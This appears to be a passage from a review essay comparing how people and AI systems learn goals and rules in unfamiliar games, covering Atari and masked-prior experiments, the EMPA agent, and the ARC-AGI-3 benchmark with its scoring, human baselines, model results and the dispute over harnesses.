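Molinaro and Collins also used the time students took to collect good outcomes as a sign of how easily they could evaluate those outcomes. In Experiment 2, the average time fell from 422 milliseconds in the first blocks with goals to 316 milliseconds in later blocks that reused the same images, and it fell more sharply when there was a simple rule. Students whose collection times differed more between two kinds of block also tended to have a larger difference in learning between them.

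The researchers used a standard learning model to find out which part of the process suffers. After each outcome, the model updates the value of the chosen key:

Q_new = Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and α is the *learning rate*. Each of the three keys starts with a value of 1/3. After two correct presses, the value of the right key reaches 0.83 if α is 0.5, but only 0.63 if α is 0.25. Models in which goals reduced the learning rate fitted better than models in which goals made choices more random. A version that calculated the learning rate from each student's collection times did at least as well as one with a separate learning rate for every condition, and had fewer adjustable parameters.

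This supports the idea that evaluating an outcome competes with learning from it, but does not establish which causes which. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that a student who has already learned the right key may collect the outcome faster because they expect it to be good. They also leave open how people find the rule. Their model takes the evaluation of each outcome as given and does not describe compression, so a good fit cannot show that compression took place. The behavioural comparison in Experiment 2 is the stronger evidence.

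The participants were Berkeley undergraduates who took part online for course credit. The researchers excluded 13 of 67 in Experiment 1 and 20 of 71 in Experiment 2, mostly for not paying attention or not understanding the task. The results therefore describe fairly attentive young adults who learned from feedback that was always correct. Participants were also given their goals, and people may find it easier to keep track of goals they choose themselves.

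A compressed rule could also cause errors in a new setting. Suppose a student has learned that every goal is a filled figure, and the next block contains a filled figure of a kind she has never seen. Using her rule, she would classify it as a goal immediately and with little effort, even if it isn't one. Molinaro and Collins suggest testing whether people make systematic mistakes of this kind when a rule leaves out something that turns out to matter.

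## Controlled comparisons of people and machines in unfamiliar video games

In most of the laboratory studies, experimenters told participants a lot about the task. A player who opens a video game without instructions gets no such help. Researchers can also give the same game to a machine, and they can alter the game to find out which kinds of knowledge a player relies on.

### Fifteen minutes of Atari

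In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play one of four Atari games they had never played. They told participants only which keys they could use and that they should try to figure out how the game worked. Each person played for at least 15 minutes.

Tsividis and colleagues compared people with Double DQN (DDQN), a *deep reinforcement learning* algorithm. It trains a neural network by trial and error to estimate the value of each action from the pixels on the screen. They chose two games in which people beat the fully trained algorithm (Frostbite and Venture) and two in which it beats people (Amidar and Stargunner).

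Players scored better than random play within the first minute. In all four games, they took only a few minutes to pass the score the algorithm reaches after 115 hours. In every game except Amidar, they also matched a professional tester who had practised for two hours. That last comparison favours the players, because their learning curves show each person's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average over 20 games. Tsividis and colleagues also point out that the algorithm has to learn to interpret images from scratch.

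To find out why people learn so quickly, researchers had new groups of players try Frostbite, a game with ice floes, fish, birds and an igloo, under different conditions. One group first read the original instruction manual. Another watched a video of a fairly good player for 86 seconds. A third played a blurred version in which the birds and fish were unrecognisable.

| Condition | Players | Average score in the first game | 95% confidence interval |
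|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched a video first | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual first | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Watching the video or reading the manual improved a player's first game as much as about five minutes of playing without help. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that people used this information to build a model of the game instead of copying a successful way of playing. This is convincing for the manual, which contains no moves to copy, but the people who watched the video may have imitated what they saw. The manual also explained the goal and the roles of the objects together, so the experiment does not show whether players lacked knowledge of the reward function or of the dynamics.

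The blurred version is weaker evidence. Tsividis and colleagues expected specific knowledge about birds and fish to matter little, partly because the birds in Frostbite push the player around, which real birds can't do. But the water, ice floes and igloo were still easy to recognise after blurring. The averages are also so imprecise that blurring could have lowered scores by around 200 points, more than half of a normal first score.

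### One game with its visual clues removed

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) changed how a game looked while keeping its rules, reward and shortest route to the end the same. The player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, collects a key and takes it to a door. The only reward is +1 for reaching the door with the key. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

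| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need a special sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
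| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this visual knowledge masked at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

The researchers also tested one version rotated so that things fell sideways and another with the arrow keys reversed. Players took about 3 minutes to finish each.

The version with plain blocks shows that players of the original game inferred most of what they needed to know about the reward function from the pictures, before they earned any reward. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

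#### Which knowledge matters most

Dubey and colleagues rank first the very general assumption that things that stand out from the background are worth investigating, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. Knowledge of what particular objects are and knowledge of which surfaces can be stood on or climbed come next, at about the same level, and knowledge of how to operate an object comes last. Infants seem to acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the same order, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months. The parallel is suggestive, but with so few items the two orders could match by chance.

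The finishing times exaggerate the differences, because some versions remove two kinds of knowledge. The decoy version also uses plain blocks, and the version with no two platforms alike also disguises the empty space. Subtracting the time for the simpler version in each case gives the added cost:

| Knowledge removed | Added minutes |
|---|---|
| Distinct objects are worth investigating | 3.4 |
| Things that look alike behave alike | 2.9 |
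| Which surfaces to stand on or climb | 2.9 |
| What the objects are | 2.5 |
| How to climb a ladder | 1.8 |
| Which way things fall | about 1.2 |
| What the arrow keys do | about 1.2 |

The order is almost the same, but the first four are now close together. The increases from removing each one separately add up to 11.7 minutes, but removing all four at once added about 18. Players can probably use one kind of knowledge to make up for the loss of another. Someone who doesn't recognise a ladder can still notice that it looks like the one she has just climbed, unless every ladder looks different.

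Even 18 minutes may be too low, since many people gave up on the hardest version and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing. But the meaningless patterns that filled the screen in that version may themselves have slowed people down. *Human-level but not human-like* reports that people finished a game much faster when they could see only their own position than when they could see the screen but their visual knowledge was useless. Some of the 20 minutes may therefore have been spent looking for meaning in the patterns.

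#### The same changes for a machine

Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent to check whether the altered games were simply harder to see. The alterations can't disrupt prior knowledge in an agent that has none, so it should slow down only if the new pictures are harder to process. The researchers used a smaller game because the one in the main experiment was too difficult for the algorithms of the time.

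People finished the smaller game in under a minute with about 3,000 key presses. They needed about 6,500 when the pictures no longer gave clues. The agent, which used a programmed form of curiosity to explore, needed about 4 million with or without the clues. Masking the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the climbable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent's performance.

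Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the time the agent needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional neural network, which applies the same visual filters across the screen and so treats similar patterns alike. The network's design therefore gave the agent a prior about visual similarity.

This test supports their interpretation of the human results, but it could easily miss a moderate effect. Each average comes from five runs, and the researchers counted only runs in which the agent succeeded. If a change had made the agent fail more often without slowing its successful runs, the averages would not show it.

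#### When the prior is wrong

Dubey and colleagues also built a game in which prior knowledge hurt. The screen showed a robot and a princess, with other rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The players made the same mistake as the kitchen robot that considered only mugs. They assumed that reaching the princess was the whole goal, and the game ended when they reached her, before they could find evidence against this assumption.

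### An agent that starts with knowledge of objects

If prior knowledge makes people fast, a machine with similar knowledge should be fast too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent.

EMPA represents each game as a short program in the Video Game Description Language. The program lists the kinds of object, how each one moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible programs. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to score them by how well they explain its observations so far, given its own actions. Each program contains a reward function (the conditions for winning and losing) and the dynamics, so EMPA infers the two together.

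EMPA gives every program in its language the same prior probability, and any game that the language cannot express has a probability of zero. EMPA also assumes that objects affect each other only when they touch, that the same contact always has the same effect unless the player's own condition has changed, and that a game ends when no objects of some kind are left. These assumptions let it learn a rule from a single collision.

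#### How EMPA learns a game

In one game, the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding spiders. EMPA learns it like this:

1. It stays still for 15 steps and watches how the spiders move.
2. It lists the kinds of object it has never touched and plans a path to one of them. By touching things, it learns that walls block movement and spiders are deadly.
3. It picks up the key. Since it is now carrying something, the other objects may affect it differently, so it plans to touch them again.
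4. It touches the door while holding the key and wins. On later maps, it can plan a path to the key and then the door straight away.

EMPA uses a similar method to look for other ways to win. Once it learns that it can remove a certain kind of object, it tries to remove all of them to see whether the game ends.

It plans by running its most probable program as a simulator and searching through possible futures. Most of these futures contain no win or loss, so EMPA also gives itself smaller rewards for progress. If it believes that it wins by removing all n objects of some kind, the rewards for progress add up to

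100/n − d/n²

where d is the distance between the nearest of these objects and whatever can remove it. Suppose three diamonds remain and the nearest is six squares away. The position is worth 100/3 − 6/9, or about 32.7. A step towards the diamond raises this to 32.8. If EMPA picks up the diamond and the next one is four squares away, the value jumps to 100/2 − 4/4 = 49. The small changes guide each step, and the large ones mark the completion of a subgoal.

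#### Results on 90 games

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple arcade games and puzzles, with 20 people playing each game. Some were versions of classics such as Frogger and Space Invaders, and many were variants with altered objects or goals. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours varied between players, so players could not tell what an object was from its appearance. The researchers excluded games that a participant recognised.

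They measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. One who wins two levels in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, which is about 1,600 times lower.

EMPA was more efficient than people on roughly two thirds of the 90 games, and within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79. This is a loose standard for "human-level", since an agent nine times less efficient than people would meet it. Still, DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of them. Rainbow, a later deep reinforcement learning algorithm, did no better on average.

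The difference is clear in Bait, a game in which the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN won the first level as quickly as people did, but took 250,000 steps to win the first two and did not win any of the others within a million steps.

EMPA also behaved somewhat like people. Both headed directly for objects they had not yet tried and touched deadly objects only a few times. DDQN typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

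The comparison with DDQN and Rainbow is less informative than it looks, because people usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when both algorithms were still moving mostly at random. Tsividis and colleagues say they included the algorithms to measure the gap between them and people, not as serious accounts of how people learn.

#### Removing parts of EMPA

When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random moves, the agent failed badly in games that require several steps in the right order. In the game with the spiders, for instance, a random explorer is unlikely to pick up the key and reach the door before it has learned that doing so wins.

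They also removed parts of the planner, such as the rewards for subgoals, the rewards for getting closer, and a rule that skips imagined states with nothing new in them. With one part removed, EMPA failed to win any level in some games, and it failed in more games when they removed several. The reduced versions failed about as often as DDQN, so an agent that knows the right kind of rules also needs to explore and plan well with them.

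However, every version of EMPA had the language of rules, which contains most of its prior knowledge, so the experiment does not measure how much that knowledge contributes.

### Whether prior knowledge explains the gap

Dubey and colleagues give good evidence that people depend on prior knowledge, because the versions of their game differed in appearance but not in rules. EMPA shows that an agent with a lot of built-in knowledge can learn some games about as efficiently as people. It is harder to conclude that knowledge accounts for the difference between people and deep reinforcement learning.

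EMPA had several other advantages over DDQN. DDQN received an image, while EMPA received a list of the objects, their positions and their collisions. EMPA also knew from the start which object it controlled and which objects were walls. The games paused while EMPA planned, for up to 24 hours per game, but they did not pause for people. A fairer test of prior knowledge would be to give a deep reinforcement learning agent the same list of objects.

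EMPA also represents rules in the language in which the games are written, so its list of possible rules nearly always includes the true ones, which solves much of the learning problem in advance. It could never represent the goal of a game won by lining up three blocks, because it considers only goals in which some kind of object runs out. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question how well their approach would work in environments that fit the agent's assumptions less closely.

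People get a similar advantage from game designers. A designer draws a key because players know what keys do, and usually makes things fall downwards. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes a 2026 paper by Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues, which describes well-designed games as "expertly tailored to human capabilities". Part of what looks like fast learning comes from this match between the game and the player. When Dubey and colleagues broke the match with misleading pictures, players took 6.1 minutes, longer than the 4.3 minutes they needed with no meaningful pictures.

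This bias matters less if the aim is to compare machines specifically with people. *AI Gamestore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating machines against "the broad spectrum of human general intelligence" using games made for people. Games that suit human intuitions are reasonable for that purpose, but they cannot show which learner would do better in an environment nobody designed.

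The usual comparisons also count only the time spent in the game. The agent in Dubey and colleagues' smaller game needed 4 million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play. A 20-year-old has spent more than 100,000 waking hours learning about objects, gravity and often other video games. The source of a machine's knowledge matters little if the goal is only for it to handle a new game. But a comparison meant to test whether people have a better method of learning has to count those years or give the machine comparable experience. Machines can acquire priors from earlier tasks, as the meta-learning experiments showed, and Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether a machine could learn what they built into EMPA.

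### Whether people still learn new games faster

Togelius and his colleagues argue that people still learn an unfamiliar game much faster than any AI system. Their paper covers reinforcement learning, planning programs and large language models, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*. Reinforcement learning agents tend to fail when a game changes slightly, for example in its colours. Planning programs, such as those for chess and Go, need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models have learned mainly from text rather than from play, and their successes often depend on software that people wrote for a particular game.

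The Popular Science article also mentions SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind system that uses the Gemini language model and can play some 3D games it did not train on. Togelius and his colleagues think such systems are still well behind human players.

The article misleadingly compares an agent that needs four million inputs, or 37 hours, with people who usually figure out a new game's mechanics in under 10 hours. The agent's figure matches the result that Dubey and colleagues published in 2018 for a very small game, which people finished in under a minute, while the 10-hour figure describes people learning new games in general.

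The paper's claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen before is the one most likely to be out of date. Togelius had some evidence for it. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark he helped create, tests language models on the same family of arcade games that many of EMPA's games came from. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he says that every language model he tried on an updated game benchmark failed. But "almost certain failure" is too strong for late 2026, given how well the best language models had by then scored on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions.

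Results on well-known games are less relevant. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt in September 2026. The model wrote its own *harness*, the software around a language model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and sends its actions. This weakens the objection that language models rely on people to build such software for each game. But NetHack is decades old, and Kenny describes the run as open book, with access to the game's source code, so the model did not have to discover the goal or the rules.

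A model can also know a game and still play it badly. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) reports on a study in which recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, played the card game Slay the Spire at its highest difficulty and struggled in the later stages because they played too safely.

Togelius and his colleagues propose a much harder test. A system would have to play any of the 100 most popular games on the Steam or iOS store, without training on them, after no more playing time than a person needs. Winning NetHack with access to its source code falls far short of this test, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 are far smaller than most commercial games. Their claim that people learn commercial games faster than machines still stands. The test would still favour human players, though, because games rarely become popular if people can't work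 out how to play them.

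## ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that test whether a machine can work out what to do in a new environment as efficiently as a person. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it in March 2026. Nobody tells the player the goal, the rules or what the keys do. The designers also tried to leave out visual clues like the ones Dubey and colleagues masked in their game to find out how much players relied on them.

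The best score at the launch was about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### What the player sees

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any square. Many games offer only some of these. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help, and a machine can take any amount of time between moves.

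Each game has several levels, and finishing one leads to the next. The first is deliberately easy and serves as a tutorial. A player who finishes it, even by luck, has seen one winning position and can infer from it what the game rewards. Later levels combine what she has learned with new rules.

The designers limited the games to what psychologists call *core knowledge*. A player needs to understand that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and insides, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

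These limits remove less prior knowledge than they seem to. The games still have levels and sometimes lives, which anyone who has played video games will recognise. The machines also get a hint, because their instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A learner that knows it is in a game can assume that somebody designed a way to win and that it probably involves the objects on the screen.

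### One game from the first move to the goal

One of the public games is named with a code, ls20, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. The player sees a small block in a maze, a framed symbol elsewhere in the maze, a second symbol in a corner of the screen, and a bar.

She might learn the game like this:

1. She presses a key and the block moves. Three other keys move it in other directions, so she now knows what she controls.
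2. The bar shrinks as she moves. It could be a measure of progress, but when it runs out she loses one of her three lives and starts again. She concludes that it is a limit on her moves.
3. The framed symbol stands out, so she steers the block to it. The level does not end.
4. She moves the block over a small marker in the maze, and the symbol in the corner turns.
5. She notices that the corner symbol now matches the framed one. She goes back to the frame, and the next level appears.

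Her first guess about the reward function was "reach the frame", and step 3 ruled it out. Two other guesses fit her win in the tutorial equally well: "touch the marker, then reach the frame" and "make the symbols match, then reach the frame". They predict different results only on a level where one touch of the marker isn't enough to make the symbols match. On such a level, a player with the wrong guess would go straight from the marker to the frame and find that nothing happens.

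### Checks against winning by luck

An agent can win a game by chance without knowing its goal. This was a problem in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), an early trial with three public games. The best entry in the accompanying competition, StochasticGoose, trained a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up built a map of the positions it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both searched widely for a winning combination of actions.

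The designers ran random players on every game in the full benchmark. One check required that random play not beat any level within 50,000 steps. A stricter check required that it not beat any level after the tutorial within a million steps. The designers also mapped the positions a player can reach from the start of a level and the moves that connect them, then used the map to estimate the chance that random moves would win, which they limited to 1 in 10,000.

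The first level of ls20 is far above that limit, at 1 in 355, but the designers accept some lucky wins on tutorial levels. These checks don't stop an agent from searching systematically, which usually works better than moving at random, so the scoring has to penalize such a search.

### How the score works

ARC Prize counts every action that affects the game. Reasoning and calculation between moves are free. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a actions, then

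level score = (h / a)²

A machine's score on a level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the number of actions the machine takes. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%, so a long search scores very little even when it succeeds. To save money, ARC Prize stops a machine once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, at which point it could score at most about 4% for that level.

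Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3. It scores

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 15 = 10%

Very different kinds of play can produce the same low total. An agent would score 0.5% if it finished only the tutorial in every such game, using about 3.7 times the baseline number of actions, or if it played one game in 200 perfectly and learned nothing in the others.

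A machine that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, although the paper's formula, read literally, squares the 1.15 and allows 132%. The extra credit can make up for levels the machine finished slowly in the same game, but the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished.

#### Who counts as the human baseline

The human baseline has changed since the launch. In March, the second-best of ten first-time players set it, and a machine got no extra credit for beating it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the April revision of the paper, ARC Prize ranks everyone who finished a level by number of actions and uses the upper median, such as the third of four or five people.

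Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 31 and 50 actions. The old baseline is 15 and the new one is 20. A machine that takes 30 actions would score 25% under the old baseline and 44% under the new one.

Both versions leave out people who never finished the level. This could exclude many people, since a game can enter the benchmark if as few as two of the ten people who try it finish every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore reflects how the games were selected, and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. Testers tried 414 candidate games, and the designers sent back those that too few people could finish.

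The Decoder warned that the benchmark does not measure people and machines on the same scale. OpenAI quantifies the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimating from the official logs of people's games that the average human tester would score 48%. But Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%.

OpenAI benefits if people look worse at the games, but its figure fits the scoring rules more easily. A person scores zero on every level she doesn't finish, and squaring lowers the scores of uneven players. Someone who takes twice the baseline number of actions on half the levels and half the baseline on the rest gets 25% on the first group and the maximum of 115% on the second, for an unweighted average of 70%. A score of 100% therefore describes a player who consistently matches the median of those who succeeded,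 which is better than most people who tried.

The testers also had more experience than "first contact" suggests. They were members of the public who came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and earned at least $115, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each played about nine games on average. By the ninth, a tester would have known that the first level is a tutorial and that odd-looking objects are worth touching.

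### Scores through 2026

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 *semi-private* games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test. It keeps another 55 fully private for its prize competition. The remaining 25 are public. They are easier than the others and cover fewer kinds of rules.

| Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March launch) | 0.50% |
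| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness (September) | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness (September) | 99.9% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the April revision. In March, the best score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form only the provider can read, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

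ARC Prize ran Astra with several amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

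More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, probably because Astra didn't have to repeat the same reasoning before every move there. More reasoning also lowered the total cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. If that median is close to the scoring baseline, this figure must come from the Provider Adapter runs, because an agent that beat the baseline that often would score far above Astra's Standard score of 62.7%. Astra could have earned the Standard score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline. But an agent that matched the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game and never finished the fifth would score a similar 66.7%. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes,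 ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only for the public set, so outsiders can't check which description is closer.

### How earlier models went wrong

In the spring, the best models were failing almost completely on the benchmark. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and published its analysis on May 1 as *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

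One common mistake was to notice what an action did without fitting it into a model of the whole game. In ls20, for example, a player might see that the marker turns the corner symbol but never ask what the turning is for. She has learned part of the dynamics but hasn't connected it to winning, so she has no reason to use the marker and may wander until she runs out of moves.

The models also mistook new games for ones they knew. Someone who decides that a game is Tetris because it has coloured blocks will try to complete rows, and may blame each failure on bad play instead of doubting the goal. The kitchen robot that considered only mugs had the same problem. ARC-AGI-3 leaves familiar objects out of its games so that recognising them doesn't help players, but a model can still think it recognises one.

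Some developers have tried to make models separate guesses from knowledge. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that rates its confidence in each note it makes, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule it has confirmed repeatedly. Such ratings might help an agent that has called a game Tetris to go back and test the idea.

The errors are not good evidence of how well these models could reason under better conditions, because the harness was also making them forget.

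### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI raised this problem on July 29. Its researchers had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8%. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The harness kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn.

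The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, so at most 42 frames fit, even with no other text. If a model learned on its third move what the marker does, it would no longer have that frame by its fiftieth move.

OpenAI turned on two general settings in its programming interface, one that kept Sol's reasoning and another that summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

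The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because Sol's score comes from the easier public games and Opus 5's comes from the semi-private ones. OpenAI's result shows how much memory helped Sol, but it doesn't show which model was better.

Chollet replied that a harness is off limits if someone built it for ARC-AGI-3 or if it contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between providers, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. This distinction seems right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The September results also independently support OpenAI's diagnosis, since ARC Prize itself ran Astra on games that OpenAI had not published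 or chosen, and the score at maximum effort rose from 62.7% to 98.6%.

The Provider Adapter result is more relevant for comparing models with people. The human testers could remember why they had made their earlier moves, and testing a model without this memory measures its ability to write notes as well as its ability to learn. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

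#### Harnesses that contain human knowledge

ARC Prize originally avoided harnesses because they can introduce human insight. It had commissioned researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, and then tested them on the rest of the public set. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its own history. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

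The researchers had three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. Unless they had seen some version of TR87 elsewhere, their harness worked on one new game and failed on another. ARC Prize instead concludes that success on games the builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder likewise describes TR87 as known and the other game as unfamiliar. The result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid actions. It also suggests, well before OpenAI's post, that poor access to earlier steps was part of the models' problem.

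The clearest cases of human knowledge in a harness come from the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores, including 95.3% for a harness that the foundation gave as much human intelligence as it could. A version of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, scored 5.2% after being adapted to the games with memory and code execution. The foundation has also released a program that gets 100% by replaying people's moves.

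Other near-perfect scores are harder to interpret. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. The research behind its harness found that keeping the history in a log and looking up only the relevant parts used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than WorldModeler and Schema, two specialised harnesses with similar scores. Such self-reported results on public games, including Schema's, are better evidence of what a good memory system can achieve than of how a model handles a game that neither it nor its developers have seen.

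Agno, another company that makes agent software, has its agents write down what they learn about the games. A small Gemini model scored 37.33 when it started without notes and 96.42 when it started with notes from GPT-5.6. These self-reported scores suggest that a player who already knows the goal and the rules can score near the top without being good at discovering either.

This also matters for models that start without notes, because they may have gained equivalent experience in training. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think once used their numbering of colours in its reasoning, although its instructions didn't mention the numbering. A company could generate millions of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The private games differ from the public ones to make such training less useful,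 but a model trained on enough varied games could still start with a good prior over what designers tend to reward.

After training of this kind, prior knowledge rather than fast learning would explain a score. The score would still be meaningful, because people who grew up with video games have similar prior knowledge.

### What a high score shows about inferring goals

To finish a level efficiently, a player needs the goal, the rules and a good plan, and the score combines all three. ARC Prize describes Astra turning unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented to keep track of the game and plan its moves. This is good evidence that Astra modelled the dynamics well, but it is less informative about how Astra worked out what would count as a win.

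The scoring also gives the least weight to the first level, where inferring the goal is hardest because the player has only the pictures and her prior knowledge, with no earlier win as an example. In a five-level game, the first level is worth only 1/15 of the total, and extra credit from later levels can replace most of that. An agent that takes five times as many actions as the baseline on level 1, and about 3% fewer on each of the other four, still scores 100%.

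Astra probably did better than this on first levels. If the 55 semi-private games have five levels each, Astra failed to beat the median person on about 11 of the 275 levels. Even if all 11 were first levels, it beat the median person on the other 44 first levels. It seems to have found its first win quickly in most games. Like people, it could have done this by guessing the goal in advance or by exploring well and recognising the win when it came.

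ARC Prize compares the best first attempts with the fewest moves that someone who already understood the game would need. The difference is the number of extra moves that discovery took, but it doesn't separate the moves used to find the goal from those used to learn the rules. The Frostbite experiment with the manual didn't separate learning the goal from learning the rules either.

A simple control could separate the effort of inferring the goal from the effort of learning the rules. Researchers could give one group of players no information, tell a second group only the goal, and tell a third group both the goal and the rules. If the groups took 40, 30 and 12 actions to finish a first level, knowing the goal would save 10 actions, and also knowing the rules would save another 18. If a machine took 40, 38 and 12 actions under the same conditions, it would match people when given no information,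 but being told the goal would save it only 2 actions. This would suggest that the machine was already good at guessing the goal.

Even this would test only goals whose completion is clearly signaled, because a new level appears as soon as the player succeeds. The EEG learner had no such signal, and neither did the robot whose owner thought the cups were clean. Astra's result is strong evidence that a machine can find an unknown goal when success is unmistakable, but it doesn't show how well the same machine would do if the feedback were ambiguous or came from someone who could be wrong.

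## Trained AI systems whose learned rewards fail in new settings

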